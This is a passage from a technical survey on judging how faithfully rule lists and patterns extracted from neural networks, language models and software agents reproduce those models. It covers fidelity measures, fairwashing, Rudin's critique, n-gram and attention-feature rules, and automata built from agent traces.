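| RuleCOSI+ | 35.8 | 0.91 |

RuleCOSI+ used almost 16 more rules than RCProb without being more faithful. In NN2Rules, Lal and Mithal plotted fidelity against the number of rules and found that the first few rules account for most of the fidelity. Such a curve should start at the fidelity of the empty list, which makes only the default prediction. If it starts at zero, the first rules appear to account for agreement that the default alone provides.

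### The same rules on different inputs

The fidelity of 7/8 for the gapped and adjacent rules assumes that all eight sessions are equally common. If LFRD instead makes up 30 percent of sessions and the other seven make up 10 percent each, the gapped rule, which is wrong only on LFRD, falls to a fidelity of 70 percent and a kappa of 0.44. The adjacent rule, which is wrong only on FRD, rises to 90 percent and 0.78. As long as only these eight sessions occur, the rule whose single error is less common has the higher fidelity.

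The two-rule list from earlier ("L then R, ok", then "F then D, alert", otherwise "ok") matches the network on all eight sessions, so its score stays the same however often each one occurs. Adding a new kind of session, such as FRLD, can lower the score.

Two recent studies measured how much fidelity varies between groups of inputs, using formulas fitted to a network's outputs rather than rules. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network on California housing data from the middle 80 percent of the income range, then fitted a linear formula to approximate the network. Eshbaugh measured fidelity as *R*², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the formula reproduces. It was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the top tenth of incomes, but 0.29 in the bottom tenth.

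Eshbaugh takes the drop as a sign that the network behaves less linearly at low incomes. That may be so, but *R*² also falls when the network's outputs vary less, even if the typical disagreement stays the same. The result for high incomes is clearer. The formula imitated the network as well there as in the middle range, but the network's predictions were much worse, and the formula was more accurate than the network. Measuring fidelity alone would therefore have missed the decline in the network's accuracy.

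In a second experiment, on medical costs, the linear formula had an *R*² of 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the true costs. Against the true costs, the network had 0.87 and a linear formula fitted directly to them had 0.78. The extracted formula imitated the network well but lost the network's entire advantage over a simple linear model. This loss is surprisingly large. If both formulas were the best linear fits on the data used for scoring, the figures would imply that a simple linear correction could remove most of the network's errors. The network may have been poorly fitted, or how the data were divided may have affected the result.

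Burger studied *local* surrogates, which imitate a model around a single input. The model was a small network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. For each of 50 points where the network was almost undecided, Burger fitted a simple formula to the network's outputs on 3,000 random points nearby and tested it on 4,500 others. The average squared difference between the formula's and the network's probabilities was 0.054 over all the test points but 0.109 close to the point being explained. The formulas' skill relative to a constant prediction was 0.74 overall and 0.26 close to the point. Only 4 percent of the test points were that close, so they hardly affected the overall score.

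These numbers do not carry over to rule lists, which give a fixed output for each group of inputs instead of a smooth formula. The underlying arithmetic does, because overall fidelity is always a weighted average:

fidelity = Σ (share of inputs in group *k*) × (fidelity in group *k*)

Suppose a rule list agrees with the model on 99 percent of sessions without a password reset and on 60 percent of those with one. If resets occur in 5 percent of sessions, overall fidelity is about 97 percent, and the analyst may never notice the low agreement on sessions with resets. Fidelity is therefore worth measuring separately for groups that matter, such as long sequences, new users or inputs where the model is nearly undecided.

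Generated test inputs can also distort the fidelity score. In another of Burger's experiments, adding random noise to census records produced impossible values, mostly negative capital gains or losses, in about 73 percent of cases, while resampling real records produced none. A rule list's fidelity can change on impossible sequences without changing on those users produce.

Fidelity should be checked again when the model changes. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) retrained a fraud detector on later transactions. If an explanation is faithful, replacing its five highest-ranked features with typical values should change the detector's score. Features from explanations of the old detector still affected the retrained one, but consistently less than features from new explanations did. The explanations were lists of important features for single transactions rather than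 rules, but a rule list extracted before retraining likewise describes a model that is no longer in use.

### Criteria that rank explanations differently

Even with the model and the inputs fixed, two reasonable measures can disagree about which explanation is more faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common measures with a small example. A model has four yes/no features, all of them on, and a score of 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations give each feature an importance, and each ranks a different pair of features highest:

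| Top two features | Error in predicted drops (lower is better) | Drop when only these two stay on (lower is better) | Drop when these two go off (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best by one measure. The explanation that gives more weight to features 1 and 2 exactly predicts the effect of each single change, but those two features alone account for almost none of the score.

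Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight such measures and argue that they test different claims about the model, so the right choice depends on how people will use the explanation. Their main case is the notice US lenders must send rejected applicants, which lists the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One method for choosing the reasons splits the joint effect equally, 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed item, and the notice would give the applicant no reason to check them for errors.

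The study covers explanations of single outputs, but rules are ambiguous in a similar way. "If F then D, alert" could mean that the network gives an alert *whenever* the pattern occurs. Precision tests this claim, and only the adjacent rule passes on the eight sessions. The rule could also mean that the network gives an alert *only* when the pattern occurs. Recall tests that claim, and only the gapped rule passes. Someone who wants to avoid triggering alerts needs a rule with high recall, because missing a trigger is the worse mistake for them, while someone who wants to predict an alert with certainty needs high precision.

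### A standard with four conditions

Most studies report fidelity without setting a minimum in advance. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set one with four parts. They studied TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, networks that take a table with some labelled rows and predict the missing labels without further training. They looked for a short rule that reproduces each network's predictions, and called a rule faithful if it met these conditions:

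1. Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's.
2. Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the network's.
3. Its outputs agree with the network's on held-out data with a kappa of at least 0.8.
4. It survives an intervention that keeps only the components of the network that the rule names.

Each of the first three conditions detects mismatches that the others can miss. Correlation ignores scale, so a rule that always gave half the network's probability would correlate perfectly with it. Two predictors can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Kappa compares only the final outputs. The fourth condition tests whether the match comes from the parts of the network that the rule refers to.

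For TabPFNv2, the rule is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the attention the network gives each row at one late layer. This rule met the standard on 40 of 49 datasets. The rule for TabICLv2, which met the standard on 43, averages the network's internal representations of each class and picks the class whose average is nearest. Mitra's best rule was also a weighted vote, with a correlation of 0.89, but it failed because its accuracy was 4.5 points below the network's.

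Two details make the results less clear-cut. Elsewhere in the paper, the vote for TabPFNv2 is on average 5.0 points less accurate than the network, a larger gap than Mitra's. If both figures refer to the same rule, the gap on the nine datasets where it failed must average about 14 points or more. The main intervention on TabPFNv2 also differs from the fourth condition, which requires keeping only the named component to test whether it is enough. Biloš and colleagues instead replaced the attention weights at that layer with equal ones. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, which shows that the network needs the component.

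The thresholds are conventions, though moving the first two by 0.05 in either direction changed the result on only a few datasets. The tests can be used for mined rules if the fourth is adjusted. Since a pattern specifies parts of the input, the fourth test would keep those parts, replace everything else with neutral material, and check whether the output stays the same. In text, this has the same problem with unnatural inputs as the insertion tests described earlier.

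The gapped and adjacent rules both fail the standard because each has a kappa of 0.75. The gapped rule may also fail because it is too accurate. If session 8 was an attack and the network was right about the other sessions, the rule is 12.5 points more accurate than the network.

### What to report

A fidelity score is useful to other people only if they know how the analyst obtained it. A report on a rule list should include:

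- **Held-out inputs.** The test inputs should play no part in mining the patterns, learning the rules or choosing between lists. Related inputs belong on the same side of the split. Fabbretti and colleagues kept all the yearly records of a company together, and an analyst of user sessions can do the same with all the sessions of one user.
- **The distribution.** The report should say where the inputs came from, when, and whether anyone generated or reweighted them. It should also give the version of the model.
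- **A trivial baseline.** This is the fidelity of the default alone, measured on the same inputs. A list learned from the true labels is a useful second baseline.
- **Coverage.** The report should give the share of inputs that the non-default rules match, with fidelity on those inputs and on the rest.
- **Scores for each output.** Precision and recall should come with the number of inputs behind them. Finding 15 of 20 alerts gives a recall of 75 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 19 points either way.
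- **The number of rules.** The length of each rule matters too, and a curve of fidelity against the number of rules shows how much a reader loses by stopping early.

The entries for the gapped rule would be one rule and a default, fidelity of 7/8 against a baseline of 4/8, coverage of 5/8, four of five matches correct, and all four alerts found. The entry for held-out inputs would be "none", because the pattern came from the same eight sessions used to measure fidelity.

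## When rules match the outputs but not the reasons

Even a carefully measured fidelity score does not show whether the rules name what the model responds to. Suppose the company's login system writes a warning event (W) to the log straight after every failed password (F). Every real session that contains "F then D" then also contains "W then D", and vice versa, so a rule list has the same fidelity whichever pattern it uses, however many sessions the analyst collects. If the network responds to F and ignores W, the list with W gives the right outputs for the wrong reason, meaning that it names an event the network's output does not depend on.

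Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly without using any feature the model uses. In their example, each input is a pair of equal numbers. The model outputs 1 when the second number is at least 0, and the explanation outputs 1 when the first number is at least 0, so the two agree on every input that can occur.

### External and internal fidelity

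Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, use *external* fidelity for how well the rules match a model's outputs and *internal* fidelity for how well they match the way the model produces them. They credit this distinction to earlier work by Messalas and colleagues. Nearly all the scores in the previous section measure external fidelity.

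*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies language models that stand in for other language models, divides the internal kind further. Two models can respond to the same parts of the input, and they can also share internal mechanisms. To check whether they respond to the same parts, one deletes a part at a time and compares the effects on both models. The check works for rule lists too:

| Session | Network | List with "F then D" | List with "W then D" |
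|---|---|---|---|
| F W D | alert | alert | alert |
| W D (F deleted) | ok | ok | alert |
| F D (W deleted) | alert | alert | ok |

The deletions immediately distinguish the two lists, but the company's logs will never contain either altered session. The analyst has to create both, as in the intervention tests described earlier.

Other measures compare explanations of the two models. Some rank the features by importance for each model, then correlate the rankings or, as Dembinsky and colleagues describe, count how many of the top features overlap. Others compare counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that flip the output. Measures that use importance scores inherit the errors of the method that produced the scores.

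For rules extracted from a random forest, Bonasera and Carrizosa report the share of trees with at least one complete path in the rule list and the share with at least one condition in it, instead of using importance scores. Both tests are easy to pass. Under the second, a tree with seven conditions counts as represented if the list contains one of them. A neural network has no such paths or conditions to check.

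### Several lists for one model

The eight sessions already allow several explanations. The two-rule list from earlier places the exception "L then R, ok" before "F then D, alert". Three other patterns could serve as the exception, because they also occur in session 8 and in none of the sessions with an alert. All four lists match the network on every session, but they disagree about new ones:

| Exception | Fidelity on the eight sessions | Output on LRFD | Output on LFDR |
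|---|---|---|---|
| L then R | 8/8 | ok | ok |
| L then F then R | 8/8 | alert | ok |
| L then R then D | 8/8 | ok | alert |
| L then F then R then D | 8/8 | alert | alert |

Running the network on LRFD and LFDR would rule out three of the four lists. With hundreds of mined patterns, far more lists fit about equally well, and an extraction program usually returns one of them without reporting how many others there are.

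*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes the same situation for predictive models, where many models can be about equally accurate while computing different functions. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest error found. An analyst can define such a set for rule lists by using disagreement with the neural model as the error. A pattern that appears in every list in the set is better supported than one that appears in a single list. However, if the analyst's alphabet leaves out F, W could still replace F in every list.

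### Lists that leave out what the model uses

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how such lists affect people's judgement. They asked law students which facts a program that advises judges on bail should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted it to use past jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. Because this model was itself a readable set of rules, they could show it to some participants and show the others one of three rule sets that imitated it. The researchers asked all participants whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

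| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The fidelity scores barely help identify which rules mention race and gender. Rules that omit them can still score well because other facts in the records correlate with them. Only 41 people took part, so 9.1 percent was probably one person in eleven. Even so, a difference between one in ten and seven in ten is unlikely to be due to chance. The participants had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

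In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) found rule lists with the same defect. Their model, a random forest, predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000. The share of positive predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. One rule list agreed with the model on 90.8 percent of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. When the researchers ranked the features by importance, gender came second for the model and last for the list. Removing 7 points of the gap requires changing the output for at most 7 percent of people, and this list differed from the model on about 9 percent. On criminal records, the best list that halved the gap between racial groups agreed with the model on only 74.8 percent of people.

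Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that testing such a list on other people rarely exposes it. They used four datasets and several kinds of explanation, including rule lists. Fidelity stayed about the same on people outside the group used to fit the explanations, and also when they compared the explanations with a different model trained for the same task. They suggest computing the range of unfairness among all explanations with high fidelity. If the range is wide, the low unfairness of any one explanation means little. An auditor who can run the model can more simply calculate the gap from the model's own outputs, but someone who receives only the rules cannot.

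Rules can also name a feature that the model does not use. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that the formula depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so a formula can use race to approximate a program that uses only the other two. She argues that the fitted formula therefore cannot show whether COMPAS uses race.

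### True but deliberately partial

A list can also be incomplete but correct about every case it covers. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) designed explanations for lenders who must give rejected applicants a reason but do not want competitors to copy their model. The model is a set of rules, and it rejects any applicant who matches at least one of them. An explanation counts as faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that the applicant matches, even if it also contains extra conditions.

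For example, if the model rejects everyone with an income under $5,000, the lender may tell a 19-year-old that it rejects people aged 20 or younger with an income under $5,000. This is true, but it reveals less than the full rule because it doesn't cover older applicants. On three credit datasets, the model rejected every applicant who matched one of these explanations. When Zhong and colleagues used LIME's explanations as rules in the same way, 3 to 20 percent of the applicants the model accepted matched one.

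These explanations are still a poor guide to what the model relies on. The 19-year-old might conclude that waiting two years would help, although age has no effect on the output. Mined closed patterns can also contain irrelevant items. The definition also requires an explanation to give only one of the rules that apply. If an applicant matches one rule about income and another about something the lender would rather not mention, the lender can meet the definition by giving only the income rule. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that other reasons may exist, but the notice would not include those reasons.

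### The price of exactness

A rule list that matches the model on *every* possible input, including inputs that never occur, cannot substitute F for W or W for F, because it must also give the model's output for sessions that contain only one of them. Such a match therefore shows which parts of the input affect the output, but not that the network computes its output by applying the rules.

NN2Rules, a method by Lal and Mithal, produces such lists. In many networks, each unit is a weighted sum within certain regions of the input space. NN2Rules describes these regions by rules, layer by layer, until it has rules for the output. Lal and Mithal applied it to small networks with two hidden layers of six and three units, then shortened each list by keeping only the rules that matched at least one training record.

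| Dataset | Rules in full list | Rules in shortened list | Fidelity of shortened list | Its fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full lists have a fidelity of 100 percent, but 12,802 rules are too many for anyone to take in, and even 553 are far too many for a readable description of a nine-unit network. NN2Rules produces more rules than necessary because it considers the features in a fixed order, which splits some rules into several. Better methods might shorten the lists while keeping fidelity at 100 percent.

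The effect of shortening the rule lists on fidelity varies widely. For Adult Income, removing 96 percent of the rules lowers fidelity by less than one point, while for Cars, removing 19 of 182 rules lowers it by 5.5 points. The losses are worst on the network's mistakes, which matter most to someone looking for faults. On Nursery and Cars, the shortened lists reproduce only about half of these mistakes. The percentages are consistent with 17 of 32 mistakes on Nursery and 7 of 13 on Cars, so they are imprecise, but rules that matched no training record evidently accounted for many of the errors on new records.

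*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) suggests requiring exact agreement only in a chosen region of the input space, or only in the regions that contain data. Both options fall between exactness everywhere and agreement on a sample. For the session network, an analyst could require the rule list to match the network on all 340 sessions of up to four events. But a region of only realistic sessions leaves out those that separate F from W, so the two patterns become interchangeable again.

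### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that explanations of an opaque model "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. If an explanation is right 90 percent of the time, a user cannot tell whether a given case is among the other 10 percent, and so can trust neither the explanation nor the model. She proposes calling such rules "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

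The full NN2Rules lists don't strictly fit this argument, because they are exact but too long to replace the model. They still support its general point, since they can only be shortened by introducing errors. The point about the unknown 10 percent is weaker for extracted rules, because anyone who can run the model can check whether its output matches the rule's in a given case. That check can't show whether a matching rule gives the right reason, so Rudin's COMPAS example is a more serious problem for rule extraction than the error rate.

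For high-stakes decisions, she advises training a readable model from the start. She reports that a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1 percent, and being able to read the results and correct the data improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did. Anyone following this advice should train the readable model on the true labels, not on a network's outputs, for the reason Eshbaugh's medical-cost formulas illustrate.

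One reply is that a readable model does not help people who have to judge a model already in use. A bank's customers or a regulator cannot retrain the bank's model, and they could not learn from a new model what the old one has been doing. For them, a partial description can be enough to show a fault. If tests confirm that a classifier treats "this film" as a sign of a negative review, that is a defect, whatever else the classifier does. But a partial description cannot show that a model has no faults, and the misleading lists about bail and income would be used for that purpose. It helps if the auditor can choose what to ask. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more participants request descriptions of the bail model, for instance by race or gender, and only one of them trusted the model.

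The other reply is that readable models may perform worse. Lakkaraju and Bastani consider this typical, while Rudin calls the supposed trade-off a myth for data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages on images. Her evidence has little bearing on sequences, where the useful features are combinations that someone must first find.

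### Sequence models made of rules

Two recent studies compare rule-based or pattern-based sequence models with neural ones. *What Comes Next and Why* (Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken, 2026) presents RULES, a predictor that learns rules about which event comes next. For example, one rule might be that a customer who bought a computer case 1 to 43 days ago and a processor 2 to 21 days ago will next buy a motherboard or a power supply. Each rule that applies adds to the scores of certain events, and RULES predicts the event with the highest total. A second version, RUNES, adds scores from a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to correct the rules' mistakes.

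Bauerschmidt and colleagues also tested PPM, an older method that predicts from the last few events. They count each run of recent events that it stores as a rule. The number of rules is in brackets:

| Dataset | RULES | PPM | RUNES | Transformer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 97.6% (26) | 100% (14) | 100% | 100% |
| Commits | 19.6% (51) | 18.1% (80) | 18.3% | 20.1% |
| Chorales | 21.0% (33) | 31.4% (180) | 37.0% | 39.4% |
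| Rolling Mill | 34.1% (77) | 67.6% (9,583) | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Amazon | 6.5% (42) | 15.2% (993) | 17.6% | 17.6% |

Rudin's advice works well for Holidays and Commits, where a few dozen rules predict almost as accurately as the transformer. On the other three datasets, RULES is at most about half as accurate as the transformer. PPM's results suggest that the gap comes from the number of rules rather than the use of rules. On Rolling Mill, PPM comes within four points of the transformer, but it needs 9,583 rules. Training a readable model can therefore involve a trade-off between length and accuracy, like the one between length and fidelity in NN2Rules.

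RUNES is a compromise. Unlike extracted rules, its rules are part of the model, so a user can see exactly how much each one contributed to a prediction, but the transformer's contribution remains unexplained. Excluding Commits, where the transformer did not help, at least one rule applied to an average of 64 percent of test predictions, but to only 17 percent on Amazon. When a rule did apply, the transformer corrected a wrong prediction in 17 percent of cases and made a right one wrong in 3 percent, so in those cases the transformer decided the outcome even though a rule matched. An auditor can use the rules to find faults in their part of the model, but not to show that the whole model is sound.

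Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2025) report better results for mined patterns in *Finding the needle in the haystack*. They used PrefixSpan to find patterns of up to three events and kept those whose confidence differed clearly between two classes. A classifier using these patterns had an F1 score of 0.93 on malware, compared with 0.90 for an LSTM. Both scored 0.85 at predicting purchases from visits to a fashion website. On artificial data, the pattern classifier scored slightly higher, though both scores round to 0.90.

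The comparison favours readable models less than it seems to. The LSTM was small, and Grote and colleagues acknowledge that deeper networks often do better. On the two real datasets, a classifier given only which events had occurred, not their order, scored 0.92 and 0.86, so the ordered patterns added little by this measure. The malware data also yielded 23,161 statistically significant patterns. XGBoost combined the patterns, using 44 decision trees for malware and 50 for the website. Its inputs are readable, but anyone who wanted a short list of rules for its decisions would have to extract one.

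## Extracting rules from language models and agents

The models in the earlier sections read a whole sequence and give one of a few outputs. A language model that writes text gives a probability, at every position, for each token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. The software then picks a token and adds it to the input for the next step.

A language model produces an output for every token, so a story of 300 tokens fills about 300 rows of the table used for rule extraction instead of one, each with a slightly longer context than the last. Most outputs are rare, so a minimum support that suits "alert" would discard nearly all of them. The relevant token may also be thousands of positions back, which creates far more candidate patterns than a short review does. Agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a code editor or a web browser, add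 another difficulty because much of an agent's log consists of replies from the tools, which the model did not choose.

### Counting what follows the last seven tokens

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how well simple counts from the training data match a language model's predictions. The main model, trained on children's stories written by GPT-4, had 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

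A rule in this study looks at up to seven of the latest tokens. It keeps each one, drops it, or blanks it out so that any token can stand in its place. The rule then finds every match in the training data and counts what came next:

*P*(*t*) = count(pattern followed by *t*) / count(pattern followed by any token)

For the context "the tired dog", a rule that keeps all three words counts only what follows that exact phrase. A rule that drops "tired" counts what follows "the dog". A rule that replaces "tired" with a wildcard also counts what follows phrases such as "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". In one test story, the model's top prediction after "Roxy loved to" was "play". The best-matching rule replaced the name with a wildcard, so it counted what follows any sequence of a full stop, one token of any kind, and "loved to".

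Nguyen tested several hundred such rules on about 22,000 positions in 100 unseen stories. At each position, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether the rule and the model had the same top token.

| Rules allowed | Choice of rule | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or blank out | After seeing the model's output | 78.0% |
| Keep or drop | After seeing the model's output | 71.1% |
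| Keep an unbroken run of the latest tokens | After seeing the model's output | 65.6% |
| Keep an unbroken run of the latest tokens | Fixed in advance | 56.7% |

The fixed method in the last row, called back-off, uses the last seven tokens if that sequence occurs in the training data, otherwise the last six, and so on. The last two rows use the same rules, so the 8.9-point difference comes entirely from choosing a rule after seeing the answer.

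Only the 56.7 percent figure measures a description that someone could use to predict the model's next token in a new sentence. The 78 percent figure means that the set usually contained some rule that agreed with the model. A reader of the rules would have several hundred candidates that disagree with one another, and Nguyen's way of choosing among them begins by running the model, which already gives the next token. Fidelity, as defined earlier, requires a rule list whose output depends on the input alone.

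Nguyen acknowledges this and calls the result a description rather than an explanation, which would tell us in advance which rule applies. The paper also notes that a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own token, would agree with the model 100 percent of the time and be worthless. To show that the real rules are better than that, Nguyen reports the average distance between the probabilities of the model and the chosen rule, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. It falls from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven. That excludes the worthless case, because a rule that always predicts one token is at least 0.5 away from a model that is evenly split between two. But adding rules to the set can never increase the smallest distance, so part of the fall is automatic. Back-off, which doesn't have this advantage, only reaches 0.47.

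The gap is about the same on harder text. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia, the rule chosen afterwards agreed with the model's predictions 65.0 percent of the time, and back-off agreed 43.9 percent of the time. Extending back-off's exact match from three tokens to seven raised its agreement by only one point, from 42.9 percent.

To turn these rules into a usable description, an analyst could train a classifier, perhaps a rule learner such as PART, to choose which rule to apply in each context, and then measure how well the chosen rules match the model's predictions on new text. Nguyen also trained five copies of the model on the same stories in different orders. Where the copies gave similar predictions, some rule usually fitted well, even if the context was rare in the training data, which suggests that this approach would work in those contexts. Nguyen does not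 expect rules about literal tokens to describe much more than this, and gives a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem as an example of what they cannot capture.

### Rules for single features

Another way to deal with thousands of outputs is to explain parts of the model instead of its next-token predictions. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for individual features inside GPT-2 small in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. A feature here is a pattern in the network's internal numbers that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, has learned to detect. At any given token a feature is either active or inactive, so there are again only two outputs to explain, like "alert" and "ok".

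The features come from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Two numbers describe how a head treats a pair of input features. The *attention score* measures how strongly a feature of the current token (the query) draws on a feature of an earlier token (the key). The *value score* measures how much the key raises or lowers the output feature. Friedman and colleagues derive three kinds of rule from these scores:

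- **Skip-gram rules.** If a Canadian city appears and "speak" comes later, a feature that promotes "English" becomes active. This is a sequential pattern of two items with a gap.
- **Absence rules.** If the city is Montreal, the feature stays inactive. "Montreal" draws the attention away from other keys and has a negative value score.
- **Counting rules.** If the text names several cities, the result depends on how many of them push each way.

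The method is decompositional, since it reads the rules from the weights instead of mining texts for them. GPT-2's input features number 24,576, which makes about 600 million possible pairs, so the search has to be selective:

1. Take the 100 keys with the highest value scores for the output feature.
2. For each key, take the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. This leaves 10,000 pairs.
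3. Rank the pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by estimating from a small set of texts how much each pair affects the output feature.
4. Keep the top pairs and predict that the feature is active if any of them occurs in the text.

Some features need only one pair, such as a first-layer feature that is active mainly when "If" comes before "then". Another feature responds to vehicles in many contexts and needs a longer list. Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules per feature describe a majority of the features well. Their autoencoders have 2,048 features for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, so a full description at that rate would need almost 30 million rules.

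The test was also lenient. For each feature, the researchers used the texts in which it was most active and an equal number of random texts in which it was inactive. Random texts seldom resemble the active ones, so few of them would match a rule by mistake, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recall over precision. The even split also raises precision. For example, a rule might match 80 percent of the positions where a feature is active and 5 percent of those where it is not. Its precision would be 94 percent on an even split, but only 14 percent on ordinary text if the feature is active at 1 percent of positions.

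Skip-gram rules get worse in later layers and need more pairs. In the first layer, each input feature corresponds to a token, so a pair of features is a pair of tokens. In later layers, the input features are the results of earlier computation, so a rule has to include the rules for those features, which produces chains such as "*a*, later *b*, later *c*". The feed-forward layers in between have no such rules. Friedman and colleagues also suggest that the autoencoder's features may be the wrong units for these rules.

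Absence rules become more common in later layers too, although more than a quarter of the features already have one in the first layer. One such feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", unless "twitter" appears. To check that words like "twitter" suppress the features, the researchers added them to the start of texts that matched the skip-gram rule. Average activity fell further with each added copy. A comparison with neutral words would have made the test stronger, because a head's attention always adds up to 1 and any added word takes some of it.

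A miner that looks only for patterns accompanying an output will not find "unless *twitter* appears", because the output does not occur when that condition applies. A rule learner can find it if the analyst lets rules require a pattern to be absent. Counting rules are harder to find. One first-layer feature becomes more active as the word "games" recurs, but a table that records only whether "games" is present has the same entry for one mention as for five.

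### Four-step patterns in software agents

An agent's actions are easier to mine than tokens because the analyst can sort them into a small set of categories. The patterns depend heavily on those categories, and researchers have not settled on a standard set. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared vocabulary with three levels of 10, 46 and 120 actions, from broadest to narrowest, based on 565 descriptions of agents in research papers. When two of the researchers independently labelled 20 new sentences, their agreement (kappa) was 0.87 at the broadest level and 0.72 at the middle level. An earlier analysis of the coding agent SWE-agent sorted its commands into five groups, such as editing and submission. Gao and colleagues also label planning and evaluating in the same agent's logs, so mining them would produce different patterns under the two schemes.

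*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) sorted agents' actions into eight categories, including "explore", "generate fix" and "run tests". The study took 40 runs from each of three software repair agents (RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands), about 10 of them successful, and counted every sequence of four adjacent actions. Successful runs of RepairAgent tended to alternate between generating a fix and exploring or explaining the code. Failed runs often had several fixes in a row. In OpenHands, failed runs had more repeated searching and exploring.

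Repetition may be a result of failure, so this is not necessarily a reason to stop agents from repeating themselves. RepairAgent keeps trying until it finds a fix or reaches its limit of 40 steps, so its runs on hard bugs contain more attempts. Its failed runs averaged 40 steps and its successful ones 22. Bouzenia and Pradel say that their analysis does not establish causes.

They also checked whether each action fitted the thought the agent had written just before it. At least one mismatch occurred in 12 of 30 failed RepairAgent runs but in only 1 of 10 successful ones. Run length could explain much of this difference. The agent's overall mismatch rate was 1.4 percent per step. If that rate applied equally to every step, 43 percent of 40-step runs and 27 percent of 22-step runs would contain at least one mismatch. Ten successful runs are too few to show whether anything besides length contributes.

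Another, more basic difference from extracted rules is that these patterns relate to success and failure, which are not outputs of the model. A test suite assigns these outcomes afterwards, much as a person assigns a true label. A pattern associated with failure may help someone spot a run in trouble, but a rule that describes the agent has to predict what the agent will do next.

### A machine that accepts everything

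A finite-state machine, the kind of diagram of states and arrows that researchers extracted from recurrent networks in the 1990s, can make such predictions. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built one for each of twelve public datasets, which contain between 184 and 8,337 traces (logs of single runs) and use 6 to 42 kinds of step. Their method has three stages:

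1. Combine all the traces into a tree in which traces share a path for as long as they begin in the same way.
2. Merge all points in the tree that the same kind of step leads to.
3. Delete any arrow that occurs only once in the data, unless it is the only way out of its state.

In the trace "user, search, edit, search, execute", the two searches become one state. The machine then has a loop from "search" to "edit" and back, so it also accepts traces that repeat the loop ten times. Every machine has one state for each kind of step plus a starting state, which gives 7 to 43 states. Since a state records only the latest step, the machine is in effect a list of the adjacent pairs of steps in the data, with a count for each pair.

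Cho and colleagues evaluate the machines partly by *fitness*. They follow a trace through the machine until it has no arrow for the next step, and record the share of steps completed. The machines score at least 0.997 on new traces from every dataset. But a machine with a single state and an arrow for every kind of step would score a perfect 1, because it accepts any trace. EDSM, one of their baseline algorithms, produced this machine on each of the ten datasets for which they list its results. EDSM needs examples of impossible traces to determine when to stop merging states, and agent logs contain none. RPNI, another baseline, built too many states. Its machine for SWE-agent had 59,510 of them, which left few traces passing through each one, and its fitness was only 0.65.

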